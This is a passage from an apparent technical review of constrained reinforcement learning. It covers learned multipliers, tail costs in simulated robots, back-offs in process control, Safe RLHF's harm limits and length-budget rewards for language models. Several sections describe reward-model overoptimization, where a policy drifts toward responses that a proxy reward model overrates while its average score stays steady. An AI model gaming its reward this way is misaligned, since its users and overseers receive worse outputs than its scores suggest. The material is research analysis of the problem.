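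This buffer doesn't protect against errors in the gate model. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6, the policy aims for 0.70, and the gate model scores a certain kind of answer 0.15 too high. An answer of that kind with a gate score of 0.70 has a true quality of 0.55 and should fail, but it earns the full bonus. A gate model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so even a large error of this kind doesn't add to the scatter or widen the best buffer the way random noise in the scores would.

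### How learned multipliers make training oscillate

Instead of fixing a penalty's weight in advance, many methods for constrained training adjust the multiplier as they go. Developers set a limit d on the policy's average cost, and the policy maximizes its reward minus λ times its cost. After each batch, the software updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K · (average cost − d)).

The constant K sets the step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight that rises while the policy is over the limit and can fall once it is safely under. One experiment in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses an even simpler rule, raising λ by 0.01 after an episode that violates the constraint and lowering it by 0.01 after any other.

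The price and the policy affect each other with a delay, which can make both of them oscillate. In the running example, helpfulness is 1 − s², the score must be at least 0.6, and the correct price is 1.2. Suppose each update changes the score by a tenth of the slope of the policy's objective, λ − 2s, and changes the price by half the shortfall in the score. Starting from zero, they develop as follows:

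| Update | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.83 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| 24 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.54 | 1.09 |

The penalty weight rises as long as the score is below 0.6, so it peaks just as the score reaches 0.6. By then the weight is far above 1.2, and the score overshoots. The weight falls while the score is above 0.6, and by the time the score returns to 0.6, the weight is too low to keep it there, so the score drops below the limit again. In this example the swings shrink, and the score and weight eventually settle at 0.6 and 1.2.

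Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same pattern when they trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards. In most of their environments, costs oscillated or overshot the limit and were slow to settle. The cost and the multiplier were a quarter of a cycle out of step, which is characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller. Such a controller responds to the running total of past errors, as does the standard multiplier update. Platt and Barr noted in 1988 that the method was prone to oscillation.

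Changing the step size is only a partial fix. In the running example, if each update changes the price by a twentieth of the shortfall instead of half, the score never overshoots, but it stays below 0.6 throughout and takes about 145 updates to come within 0.01 of it. Stooke and colleagues observe that proofs of convergence rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, which implies many violations before convergence. In their robot tasks, larger steps made the swings smaller and shorter, but very large steps made the multiplier jump between extremes and reduced the reward.

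Solving for the multiplier exactly after each batch would be worse still. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution jumps from zero when the average cost is under the limit to the highest permitted value when it is over. The right value in between emerges only as the multiplier interacts with a changing policy.

Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from engineering, PID control, which adds two terms to the running total. The proportional term depends on the current violation, so it responds at once and disappears when the violation does. The derivative term raises the penalty weight while the constrained quantity is climbing, even before it reaches the limit. In the running example, adding four times the current shortfall to the penalty weight removes the overshoot, and the score comes within 0.01 of 0.6 after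 26 updates. In the robot tasks, the proportional term damped most of the oscillation while rewards stayed high.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID settings tuned for one task rarely suit another. Their method starts with the limit at the policy's current cost and tightens it smoothly, while a running estimate corrects for disturbances such as changes in the policy. It reduced the violation rate by up to 74%. *SGPC* (2026) still describes oscillation near the limit as common among methods with learned multipliers.

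Language-model developers have used learned multipliers too. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, where a cost above zero means the response is harmful. They then alternated between updating the language model and updating the multiplier. Ideally every response would have a cost of zero or less, but that is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead.

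A constraint on the average doesn't gather individual outputs at the limit, because it gives every unit of score the same weight on either side. In the bell-curve example, suppose the constraint requires an average score of 2. A weight of 2β per unit of score meets this requirement by moving the whole curve up from a mean of 0 to a mean of 2 without changing its shape. Half the outputs then score below 2, and the bands from 1.5 to 2 and from 2 to 2.5 each hold 19% of all outputs.

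## Constrained reinforcement learning: averages at the limit, episodes on both sides

Researchers who train robots and industrial controllers often limit an average cost, as *Safe RLHF* does for language models. In many of their experiments, we can check separately whether the average settles at the limit and how individual runs scatter around it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the policy observes the current state, such as a robot's position and speed, and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. An episode is one run of the task, and its return is the sum of the rewards it collects. A constrained Markov decision process also assigns a cost to each step and sets a budget d. If R is an episode's return and C its total cost, the usual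 problem is to

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over episodes.

Many experiments use the simulated robots of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In its navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone. In its speed tasks, a robot earns more reward by moving faster but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a cost budget of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a robot on a speed task is allowed to exceed the limit for an average of 25 steps per episode.

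As with an average limit on response length, half the episodes can exceed the budget. With a budget of 25, a policy whose episodes have a cost of 26 in 96% of cases and 1 in the other 4% has a mean of exactly 25, though nearly every episode is slightly over. The mean is also 25 if 75% of episodes have a cost of 0 and 25% have a cost of 100, which is four times the budget.

The last pattern can even be optimal. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a hazard, which returns 10 and costs 100, or a detour, which returns 6 and costs nothing. The best policy within the budget of 25 takes the shortcut in a quarter of episodes, so its return averages 7 and its cost averages exactly 25, although every episode costs either 0 or 100. The constraint binds with a multiplier of 0.04, because one more unit of budget would let the robot take the shortcut in one more episode per hundred and raise that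 episode's return by 4.

### Averages that follow the limit

On many benchmark tasks, the average cost settles at the limit. *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared eight algorithms on a set of simulated tasks. Their mean costs ranged from 9.3 to 10.2 on PointCircle and from 9.5 to 10.1 on AntCircle, both of which have a limit of 10. The new algorithm, also called e-COP, averaged 24.5 on a third task with a limit of 25, and 49.7 on a fourth with a limit of 50.

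Algorithms whose average cost exceeded the limit sometimes had higher returns, as one would expect if the constraint binds. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older algorithm that applies the cost limit to each policy update, had average costs of 33.3 and 35.1 on two tasks with a limit of 25, and the highest return of the eight algorithms on both.

If the limit causes this pattern, moving the limit should move the average. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) trained a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand incurred a small cost whenever it strayed outside a cylinder on its way to the ball. They trained it with CPO at cost limits of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and the average cost matched each limit for most of training. Agnihotri and colleagues also lowered the limit on the AntReach task from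 25 to 20. Depending on the settings, e-COP's mean cost fell from 24.2 to between 19.2 and 20.6, and its mean return from 71 to between 48 and 65.

These figures are averages over several training runs and many episodes, so even a single trained policy's average may be some distance from the limit. On the Grid task, e-COP averaged 71.3 against a limit of 75, with a 95% confidence interval of ±26.9 over five runs. That implies a standard deviation of about 31 between runs, so some of the five policies were probably well over the limit.

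### The worst episodes in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming took policies trained with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and ran each policy for 100 episodes. They calculated each policy's mean cost and its conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. In the example where a quarter of episodes cost 100, the mean is 25 and the CVaR is 100. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is within the budget.

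The next table shows their results for the PointGoal1 task, where the budget was 25. The three algorithms with "Lagrangian" in their names learn a multiplier during training. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth of episodes | Other nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
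| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |

The three algorithms with high returns had mean costs of 47 to 52, about twice the budget. Even without the worst tenth of their episodes, their mean costs were 40 or more, so a few terrible episodes don't explain the excess. CPO was within budget on average but accomplished little of the task, and the worst tenth of its episodes produced 73% of its total cost. Across all three tasks, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The highest figure came from SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, where its return was about zero.

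These results contradict the simple prediction that a constrained policy lands on its limit. That prediction applies to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and the policies in the table either break the constraint or earn far less return than the best one. Suppose a robot can avoid all cost by standing still, which should usually be possible if it doesn't start in a hazard. If it stood still in half the episodes and followed the TRPO-Lagrangian policy in the other half, its mean cost would be 23.5 and its return about 13, more than four times CPO's. Algorithms that miss such a simple improvement are too far from the optimum for the theory to predict their costs.

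Some of the contrast with the *e-COP* results may come from reporting. Agnihotri and colleagues chose to show learning curves that maximized reward while satisfying the constraint, whereas Tetteh and Fleming evaluated the final policy of each available run. But Tetteh and Fleming had only one to four runs for each result, and they made each policy take its average action at every step instead of sampling actions from its distribution, which could change the costs.

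### Robots with a speed limit

Speed tasks gave very different results. The speed limit in these tasks is low enough to restrict the robots. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) describes it as half the top speed a robot reaches after a million steps of unconstrained training. Tetteh and Fleming tested their algorithm, OQ-SAC, on four simulated robots. It predicts a range of possible future costs for each action and penalizes the policy by a fixed multiple of the average of the worst quarter.

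| Robot | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Hopper | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

All the policies for three of the robots were tail-safe, as were four of the five for Walker2d. The fifth had a CVaR of 28.3, slightly over the budget.

These policies don't hug the budget either. Their mean costs are far below 25, probably because the penalty is fixed. OQ-SAC penalized HalfCheetah 25 for each step of speeding, while its total return averaged about 2.9 per step. Speeding was therefore never worthwhile, and the policy left its budget unused.

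The penalty may have made the policies hug the speed limit instead of the budget. A robot that gets more reward for running faster but a heavy penalty for speeding should run just below the limit. Three variants of OQ-SAC had returns of 2,868, 2,908 and 2,948 on HalfCheetah, and another algorithm that penalizes the worst outcomes had 2,756. The returns would be similar if all four ran at nearly the same speed. Tetteh and Fleming don't report the speeds, though, so this is only a plausible reading.

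An algorithm that adjusts its penalty weight can do much worse. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 308 on HalfCheetah. Of 200 episodes from one of its policies, 85 had costs above 250, and a separate cluster had low costs. This split resembles the shortcut and detour example, except that the average was also far above the limit.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that algorithms missed the same limit of 25 on both sides. FOCOPS and PCPO earned higher returns than the proposed method on Ant and HalfCheetah but had difficulty satisfying the constraint. Other algorithms lost return because their penalties changed the gradient sharply near the limit. One of these was Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, which shows that a penalty can be difficult to optimize even if, in theory, it has the same optimum as the constrained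 problem.

### Room temperature against a comfort band

Hugging is easier to see in heating, because researchers can plot the temperature against the limit hour by hour. In *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) trained policies to heat and cool a bedroom in a Swiss research building, using a simulator fitted to more than three years of the building's data. At night the temperature had to stay between 23 and 24 °C. During the day in the heating season, the lower bound dropped to 21 °C. The reward penalized energy use and each degree outside the band, with 1 kW of power weighted the same as half a degree.

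Their simulator also let them compute the best possible plan, with full knowledge of the weather and of errors in the temperature readings. In winter this plan heats the room at full power just before the night band begins, then supplies only enough energy to hold the temperature at the limit. It makes exceptions when, for example, it has to allow for later heat from the sun. The theory predicts the same result, because a warmer room needs more energy and earns no extra reward for comfort.

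The trained policies came close to this plan but usually kept a buffer. They started heating earlier and let the room get slightly warmer than the lower bound, so it often cooled to the bound just as the night band ended. Di Natale and colleagues attribute the buffer to noise in the temperature readings, which can jump outside the band and reduce the policy's reward. On average, the policies used about as much energy as the best plan and had a little over 20% more comfort violation, excluding violations no controller could have prevented.

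Staying inside the band becomes more expensive as violations become rarer. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) measured this in a simulated Brussels house with a heat pump. They compared learned policies with model predictive control, which uses a model of the house to plan the next 24 hours and replans every 15 minutes. They counted violations in degree-hours, so two hours at half a degree outside the band count as one degree-hour.

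With a very low penalty on discomfort, the optimal choice was not to heat at all. At low to moderate penalties, avoiding one more degree-hour of violation took between 0.0004 and 0.003 kWh per square meter of floor. Moving from the highest ordinary penalty to the strictest version of each controller took 0.069 kWh per degree-hour with predictive control, and 0.13 or 0.39 with the learned policies. These figures are estimates of the multiplier in units of energy, and they rise by about two orders of magnitude as the controllers approach full compliance.

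A total violation of zero was impossible because the house could start an episode outside the band and had no cooling. Two learned policies with a limit of zero still had 7.5 and 12.7 degree-hours of violation per 14-day episode. They used 33% and 30% more energy than the same algorithms at the highest ordinary penalty. Because the limit was unattainable, their multipliers rose to the maximum the researchers had allowed.

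The house's standard controller aims for 0.2 °C above the lower bound, a buffer its designers chose, but it still had 59 degree-hours of violation. Half of this occurred in the two hours after the band changed, because the controller reacts to the current band and doesn't heat the house in advance. A fixed buffer helps with small fluctuations but not with a limit that suddenly moves by several degrees.

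### Chance constraints and back-offs

Many industrial limits need to hold in nearly every run. A chance constraint expresses this directly by requiring that

P(every limit holds throughout the run) ≥ 1 − α.

If α is 0.01, at least 99% of runs must stay within all the limits at every step. The shortcut policy described earlier meets an average limit of 25, but it fails this requirement because a quarter of its runs exceed 25.

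A back-off meets a chance constraint by making the policy aim for a stricter limit than the real one. Suppose the concentration of a chemical may not exceed 800 mg/L, and it varies randomly around the policy's target with a standard deviation of 10 mg/L. If the variation follows a normal distribution, its 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A back-off of 23 mg/L, which lowers the target to 777 mg/L, therefore keeps about 99% of runs within the limit.

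The right back-off is harder to find when there are several limits and the policy affects how much the outcomes vary. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, calculate it as follows:

1. They train a policy without back-offs and simulate many runs.
2. For each limit at each time step, they take a high percentile of the measured quantity and subtract its mean. The difference is the initial back-off.
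3. They multiply the back-offs for each limit by a scaling factor, retrain the policy, simulate again, and count the runs that stay within every limit.
4. They repeat this with different factors until the share of successful runs meets the target with little to spare. Bayesian optimization, a search method for slow calculations, picks each new set of factors.

A finite number of simulations could make the policy look safer than it is, so the target applies to a lower confidence bound on the success rate. For 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs will succeed, at least 998 of 1,000 simulated runs must succeed.

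They tested the method on a simulated reactor in which bacteria produce a blue pigment. The policy controlled the light and the nitrate supply to make as much pigment as possible, subject to limits on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of pigment to bacterial mass. They simulated the reactor once from known equations with uncertain parameters and once using only a statistical model fitted to eight runs.

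Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) applied back-offs to Q-learning in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*. They trained a second set of networks to predict the worst future violation each action would lead to. Besides the pigment reactor, they simulated a chemical reactor that had to stay below 420 K.

| Process | Runs that broke a limit, without back-offs | With back-offs | Loss of output |
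|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment, known equations (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | 49% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigment, model from eight runs (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | 76% | 3% | 11% |
| Pigment, Q-learning (Pan and colleagues) | 82% | 1% | 2% |
| Chemical reactor, Q-learning (Pan and colleagues) | 44% | 9% | 22% |

The figures without back-offs show how often an optimized policy breaks a limit when nothing makes it leave room for random variation. The rate can exceed half because a run fails if it breaks either limit at any step. Predictive control had the same problem in the chemical reactor. It kept the average temperature within the 420 K limit, but 66% of its runs exceeded it. It also had the highest output, 714, compared with 680 for Q-learning without back-offs and 532 with them.

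A small back-off reduces output by roughly its size times the multiplier. Tightening a limit can therefore reduce output slightly in one process and a lot in another, even if the policies break the limit equally often in both.

### When tighter limits don't help

Back-offs work only if the policy can reduce its violations and still do the task. Speed tasks allow this. Tetteh and Fleming retrained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with targets of 10 and 5 but still evaluated them against a budget of 25, a back-off of 15 or 20. With a target of 10, a SAC-Lagrangian policy for HalfCheetah had no cost even in its worst tenth of episodes, but its return was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. Both algorithms produced a tail-safe policy for Hopper with a target of 5, but neither target made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah. Each result comes from a single training run.

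Stricter constraints failed in navigation among many hazards. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches in 38 training runs:

- The policy pursued the goal only in states where a learned model predicted that it could avoid violations, and otherwise tried to reduce the danger.
- The policy could see how much of its budget remained, and once it had spent the budget, a penalty replaced its reward.
- The multiplier responded to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
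- A learned model predicted the distribution of future costs for each action, and the policy paid for the worst part of it.

In all four, the return fell toward zero as the constraint became stricter, but the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 still had a cost above about 130. This was no better than the 110 to 134 for the standard algorithms with high returns. On PointButton1, a second navigation task, the worst tenth had a cost of 200 to 420.

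Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that penalizing cost also discourages progress. In the highest-cost episodes, costs accumulated over much of the run, so a robot that has stopped pursuing its goal can presumably still spend a long time in a hazard.

They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run of OQ-SAC for each number:

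| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

With one, four and eight hazards, the policy kept its return near 27, but its violations became more common and more severe as the number of hazards rose. The policy trained with two hazards had the largest share of episodes within budget, but it made no progress on the task. The six episodes that went over budget had an average cost of at least 177, about seven times the limit.

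## Language-model training: scores held at thresholds and answers held to length limits

A robot's constraint threshold usually comes from outside training, for example from a speed limit. Developers of language models sometimes set a threshold to keep a policy from raising its score so far that its responses get worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the average score where this starts the proxy point. Up to that point, higher average scores go with better responses. The researchers used constrained training to bring policies to the proxy point and hold them there.

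### Finding the proxy points

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The policy read part of a conversation and wrote the next line, and its reward came from two scores. METEOR measures how closely the line's wording matches the real next line, with some allowance for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

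Human ratings would have been expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality with six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the real line and three for variety of wording. They chose metrics that would rise and then fall as training raised either score, so the experiment had proxy points by design. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether constraints can hold a policy at a proxy point than on how common these points are.

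To locate the points, they trained policies on one score at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked quality during training. They then fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores. The surface peaks at an average intent score of 0.48 and an average METEOR score of 0.23. These values differ from the peaks for each score alone, so the most useful level of one score depends on the level of the other.

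### Three kinds of constraint

They compared three constrained versions of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for training by reward. Each version learned its multipliers during training and ran five times with different random seeds.

| Version | Goal | Constraint on each average score | Where the scores went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (ξ-PPO) | Stay close to the reference model | Equal to the proxy point | Close to both proxy points |
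| Minimum (μ-PPO) | Stay close to the reference model | At least the proxy point | Reached both, but intent kept rising |
| Maximum (All-PPO) | Raise both scores | At most the proxy point | Stayed below both |

The equality version had the best final quality, slightly ahead of the minimum version. Both beat ordinary PPO, which gave the two scores fixed weights.

In theory, the minimum version should also settle at its thresholds, because raising a score further moves the policy away from the reference model for no benefit. Its intent score may have kept rising because pushing METEOR up also raised intent, and a minimum constraint doesn't push a score back down. An equality constraint can, because its multiplier can turn negative and penalize a score that is too high. The implementation may also have contributed to the rise. To keep training stable, Moskovitz and colleagues passed the multipliers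 through a function whose output is always between 0 and 1, so each score kept some positive weight even after it had met its minimum.

The maximum version rewarded the same scores that its constraints were meant to limit. In example runs, its scores and multipliers swung widely during training. Averaging several runs can hide such swings.

Moving the thresholds in either direction made the equality version worse. Lowering them by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. Raising them by 10% led the policy to push the scores past the point where they were useful. When trained three times as long, the equality version was more stable than ordinary PPO, although one of its three runs eventually fell below the METEOR threshold and lost quality.

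Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a method that used much less computation by searching for the points during a single run of twice the usual length. It tests a few pairs of thresholds, measures quality at each, and replaces the worst pair with a more promising one. The method performed well, though some searches stopped at a lower peak instead of the highest one.

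These results concern average scores and don't show that individual replies gathered at a threshold. A reply's intent score is either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.48 means that 48% of replies matched and none scored 0.48. A reply can have a METEOR score near 0.23, but the constraint may not be the cause. In three sample conversations, the replies from ordinary PPO scored 0.23, 0.22 and 0.20, and so did those from the equality version.

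### A steady score with changing quality

A threshold on a score protects quality only if responses with that score stay equally good. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that they may not. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and a 7-billion-parameter policy on the smaller models' scores. The training methods they tested included the constrained PPO of Moskovitz and colleagues.

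The constraint kept the smaller model's score near the threshold, but the gold model's score continued to change. They concluded that the smaller model's score alone may not be enough to set a threshold for when overoptimization begins. Training was also unstable, which they attributed to the learned multipliers.

A likely explanation is that the policy keeps changing its responses even when their average score stays the same. Dai, Chen and colleagues collected responses from throughout training and compared each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. When every token in a response was plausible given the reward model's training data, the smaller model agreed with the gold model about which response was better 75.9% of the time. With at least one implausible token, agreement fell to 58.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Responses with implausible tokens became more common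 as training went on. A policy can therefore replace accurately scored responses with ones the reward model overrates, without changing the average score.

This was a baseline for a competing method, so the researchers had less reason to tune it carefully. But the original experiment also gives reason for doubt, because Moskovitz and colleagues located their proxy points with policies that were free to move away from the reference model, then applied those points to policies trained to stay close to it. The two kinds of policy can reach the same average score with different replies, and those replies may differ in quality.

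### Safe RLHF's limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* limits the average of a learned cost, which is positive for harmful responses. Dai, Pan and colleagues trained in three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

The stricter limit works like a back-off. If costs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, lowering the mean from 0 to −3 would reduce the share of responses with a positive cost from 50% to 16%.

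Dai, Pan and colleagues plotted the cost of individual responses before training and after each round. The starting model's responses were split almost evenly around zero. The first round shifted responses toward lower costs, and the second left fewer with a positive cost. In the third, responses became more helpful while most remained harmless. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, and 2.45% after the third round. This drop can't be attributed to the limit alone, because each round also trained new reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses.

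One would expect a constraint on the average to shift the whole distribution. These plots show single responses, but they can't test for threshold hugging because both *Safe RLHF* and the experiments of Moskovitz and colleagues constrained averages. A test would require similar plots for a policy trained with a gate on each response.

The learned multiplier seemed useful. Dai, Pan and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favored helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favored harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than *Safe RLHF* did.

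### Objections to the cost model and the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to both the cost model and the learned multiplier. The cost model learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe and from comparisons that mark which of two responses is more harmful. Five responses to a prompt provide five labels but ten comparisons. If all five are safe, the comparisons still push their costs apart, and the least safe response can end up with a positive cost. A cost of zero would then no longer separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

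They also found that the cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, a user writing a novel asked how a character could pick a lock. The response said this wasn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The *Safe RLHF* cost model gave the response a score of 0.80, on the unsafe side, while their own classifier, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, gave it 0.05. Such examples don't show how often these errors occur. Dai, Pan and colleagues reported that the cost models from their three rounds classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses correctly, so the later two misclassified about one response in seven.

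The objection to learned multipliers is that their mathematical guarantees often apply to the average of all the policies that training passes through, while developers normally use only the last one. Pandit and colleagues replace the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty λ on any excess of the average cost over the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a λ of 100 guarantees that the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most 0.01. Guaranteeing a smaller violation requires a larger λ, but in practice they used a moderate one, which gives a weaker guarantee.

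Pandit and colleagues limit the average cost over responses, as *Safe RLHF* does. They chose this because limiting every response would make training depend on the single worst violation. Human judges preferred their model's responses in about 60% of comparisons.

### Three ways to reward length

Length limits avoid the problem of an unreliable gate model, because software can count tokens exactly. If answers pile up just under a length limit, measurement error can't be the cause. The next table shows how three common rewards treat answers with a 100-token budget.

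| Length of answer | Step | Plateau | Triangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step reward jumps at the budget, and the plateau reward bends there. Under both, answers should gather at the budget only if something else, such as accuracy, favors longer answers. The triangular reward is highest at exactly 100 tokens, so it directly favors answers at the budget.

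### An 87-token budget

In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) compared the plateau and triangular rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and lowered the budget in stages from 256 tokens to 87. The total reward also included credit for correct answers and the right format. They tested the model on GSM8K and four other sets of math problems.

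| Test set | Plateau: average tokens | Plateau: accuracy | Triangular: average tokens | Triangular: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70 | 84.6% | 89 | 86.2% |
| SVAMP | 61 | 82.0% | 90 | 85.0% |
| GSM+ | 98 | 64.6% | 110 | 67.6% |
| MATH500 | 112 | 30.8% | 201 | 37.4% |
| College Math | 132 | 13.1% | 187 | 13.4% |
| All five | 94 | 55.0% | 135 | 57.9% |

On GSM8K, the only set used in training, answers averaged 89 tokens with the triangular reward, close to the budget, and 70 with the plateau reward. The overall averages of 94 and 135 tokens seem to show that the plateau reward kept answers closer to the budget, but they are higher because they include much harder problems, on which neither policy had practiced keeping to the budget.

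Neither average shows whether individual answers clustered at 87 tokens. The prompt also included an instruction to use exactly the budgeted number of tokens, so the reward wasn't the only influence on length. But the instruction was the same for both rewards, so it doesn't explain the difference between 70 and 89.

Changing the weight of the triangular length reward barely changed answer length. When Hammoud and colleagues gave length twice the weight of correctness, GSM8K answers averaged 92.3 tokens. When they gave correctness twice the weight of length, a fourfold drop in length's relative weight, the average was 93.5 tokens and accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.3%. This stability in length is expected from a reward with a sharp bend at its peak, because the optimum stays at the peak over a range of weights.

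The schedule of budget reductions had a larger effect. With three reductions, answers ended at an average of 89 tokens, but with a single drop from 256 to 87 halfway through training, they ended at 178. The triangular reward probably explains much of this. It is zero for any answer longer than twice the budget, or 174 tokens when the budget is 87. After the single drop, a policy that had learned to write about 256 tokens received no length reward, even if it wrote slightly less. Smaller reductions kept most answers in the range where shortening them increased the reward. A policy trained with a budget of 87 from the start also reached an average of 87, so enough training can close the gap, but that policy's accuracy was only 82.7%.

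### Step bonuses and truncation on long reasoning

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, used a step reward to train a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. Before this training, its responses to four sets of math problems averaged 10,177 tokens. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −0.5, and a correct answer within the target length scored an extra 0.5.

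With these rewards, if the policy solves a problem with probability p using a long response, its expected reward is 1.5p − 0.5. If it solves the problem with probability q using a response within the target length, its expected reward is 2q − 0.5. The short response is therefore better when q is more than three-quarters of p. For a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time with a long response, a short one is better if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. Short responses should usually meet this condition on easy problems, but on hard ones the loss of accuracy may outweigh the bonus.

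They compared this bonus with truncation, which cuts off every response at a fixed length during training and marks unfinished ones wrong. The table gives average response lengths on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition.

| Rule | Limit in tokens | MATH500 average | AIME average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step bonus | 2,048 | 1,913 | 4,815 |
| Step bonus | 4,096 | 1,914 | 5,915 |
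| Step bonus | 8,192 | 2,736 | 6,589 |
| Truncation | 4,096 | 1,054 | 2,481 |
| Truncation | 6,144 | 1,351 | 2,821 |
| Truncation | 8,192 | 1,795 | 4,465 |

With a target of 2,048 tokens, responses to MATH500 averaged 1,913 tokens, and doubling the target to 4,096 left the average essentially unchanged. This suggests the first average was not a result of hugging, because if responses had been clustered at 2,048, the average should have risen with the target.

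On the AIME, the average response was more than twice as long as the 2,048 target, so many responses must have missed the bonus. This fits the three-quarters rule, since hard problems often need long reasoning. Across all four test sets, each doubling of the target lengthened the average response by only about a quarter. Accuracy was 56.9% before training, 57.1% with the shortest target and 60.2% with the longest.

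Truncation led to much shorter responses than a step bonus with the same limit. An overlong response that would have been correct loses 1.5 units of reward under truncation but only 0.5 under the step bonus. Reasoning lengths also vary widely and are hard to predict, so a policy needs a large buffer to avoid being cut off. Even so, truncation still cut off more than 10% of responses after 200 steps, down from more than 45% when training began.

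A single limit suits some problems better than others, so Liu and colleagues also let the target vary. They sorted problems into easy, medium and hard according to how many of the policy's sampled answers were correct. At regular intervals, they reset each group's target to the shortest length within which they could expect at least one correct response. One such version reached 60.3% accuracy with an average of 3,520 tokens, compared with 58.7% and 3,636 for the fixed target of 4,096. Because these targets change during training and differ between problems, any hugging would be hard to see in a histogram of all response lengths.

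### Rewarding closeness to a word limit

A 30-word summary satisfies a request for at most 100 words, but it may leave out too much. In a paper for IEICE's *20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025), Fujikoshi and Okadome tested rewards that favor outputs close to the limit. They trained two models of about 1 billion parameters to follow five kinds of length instruction, including exact lengths, upper limits and ranges.

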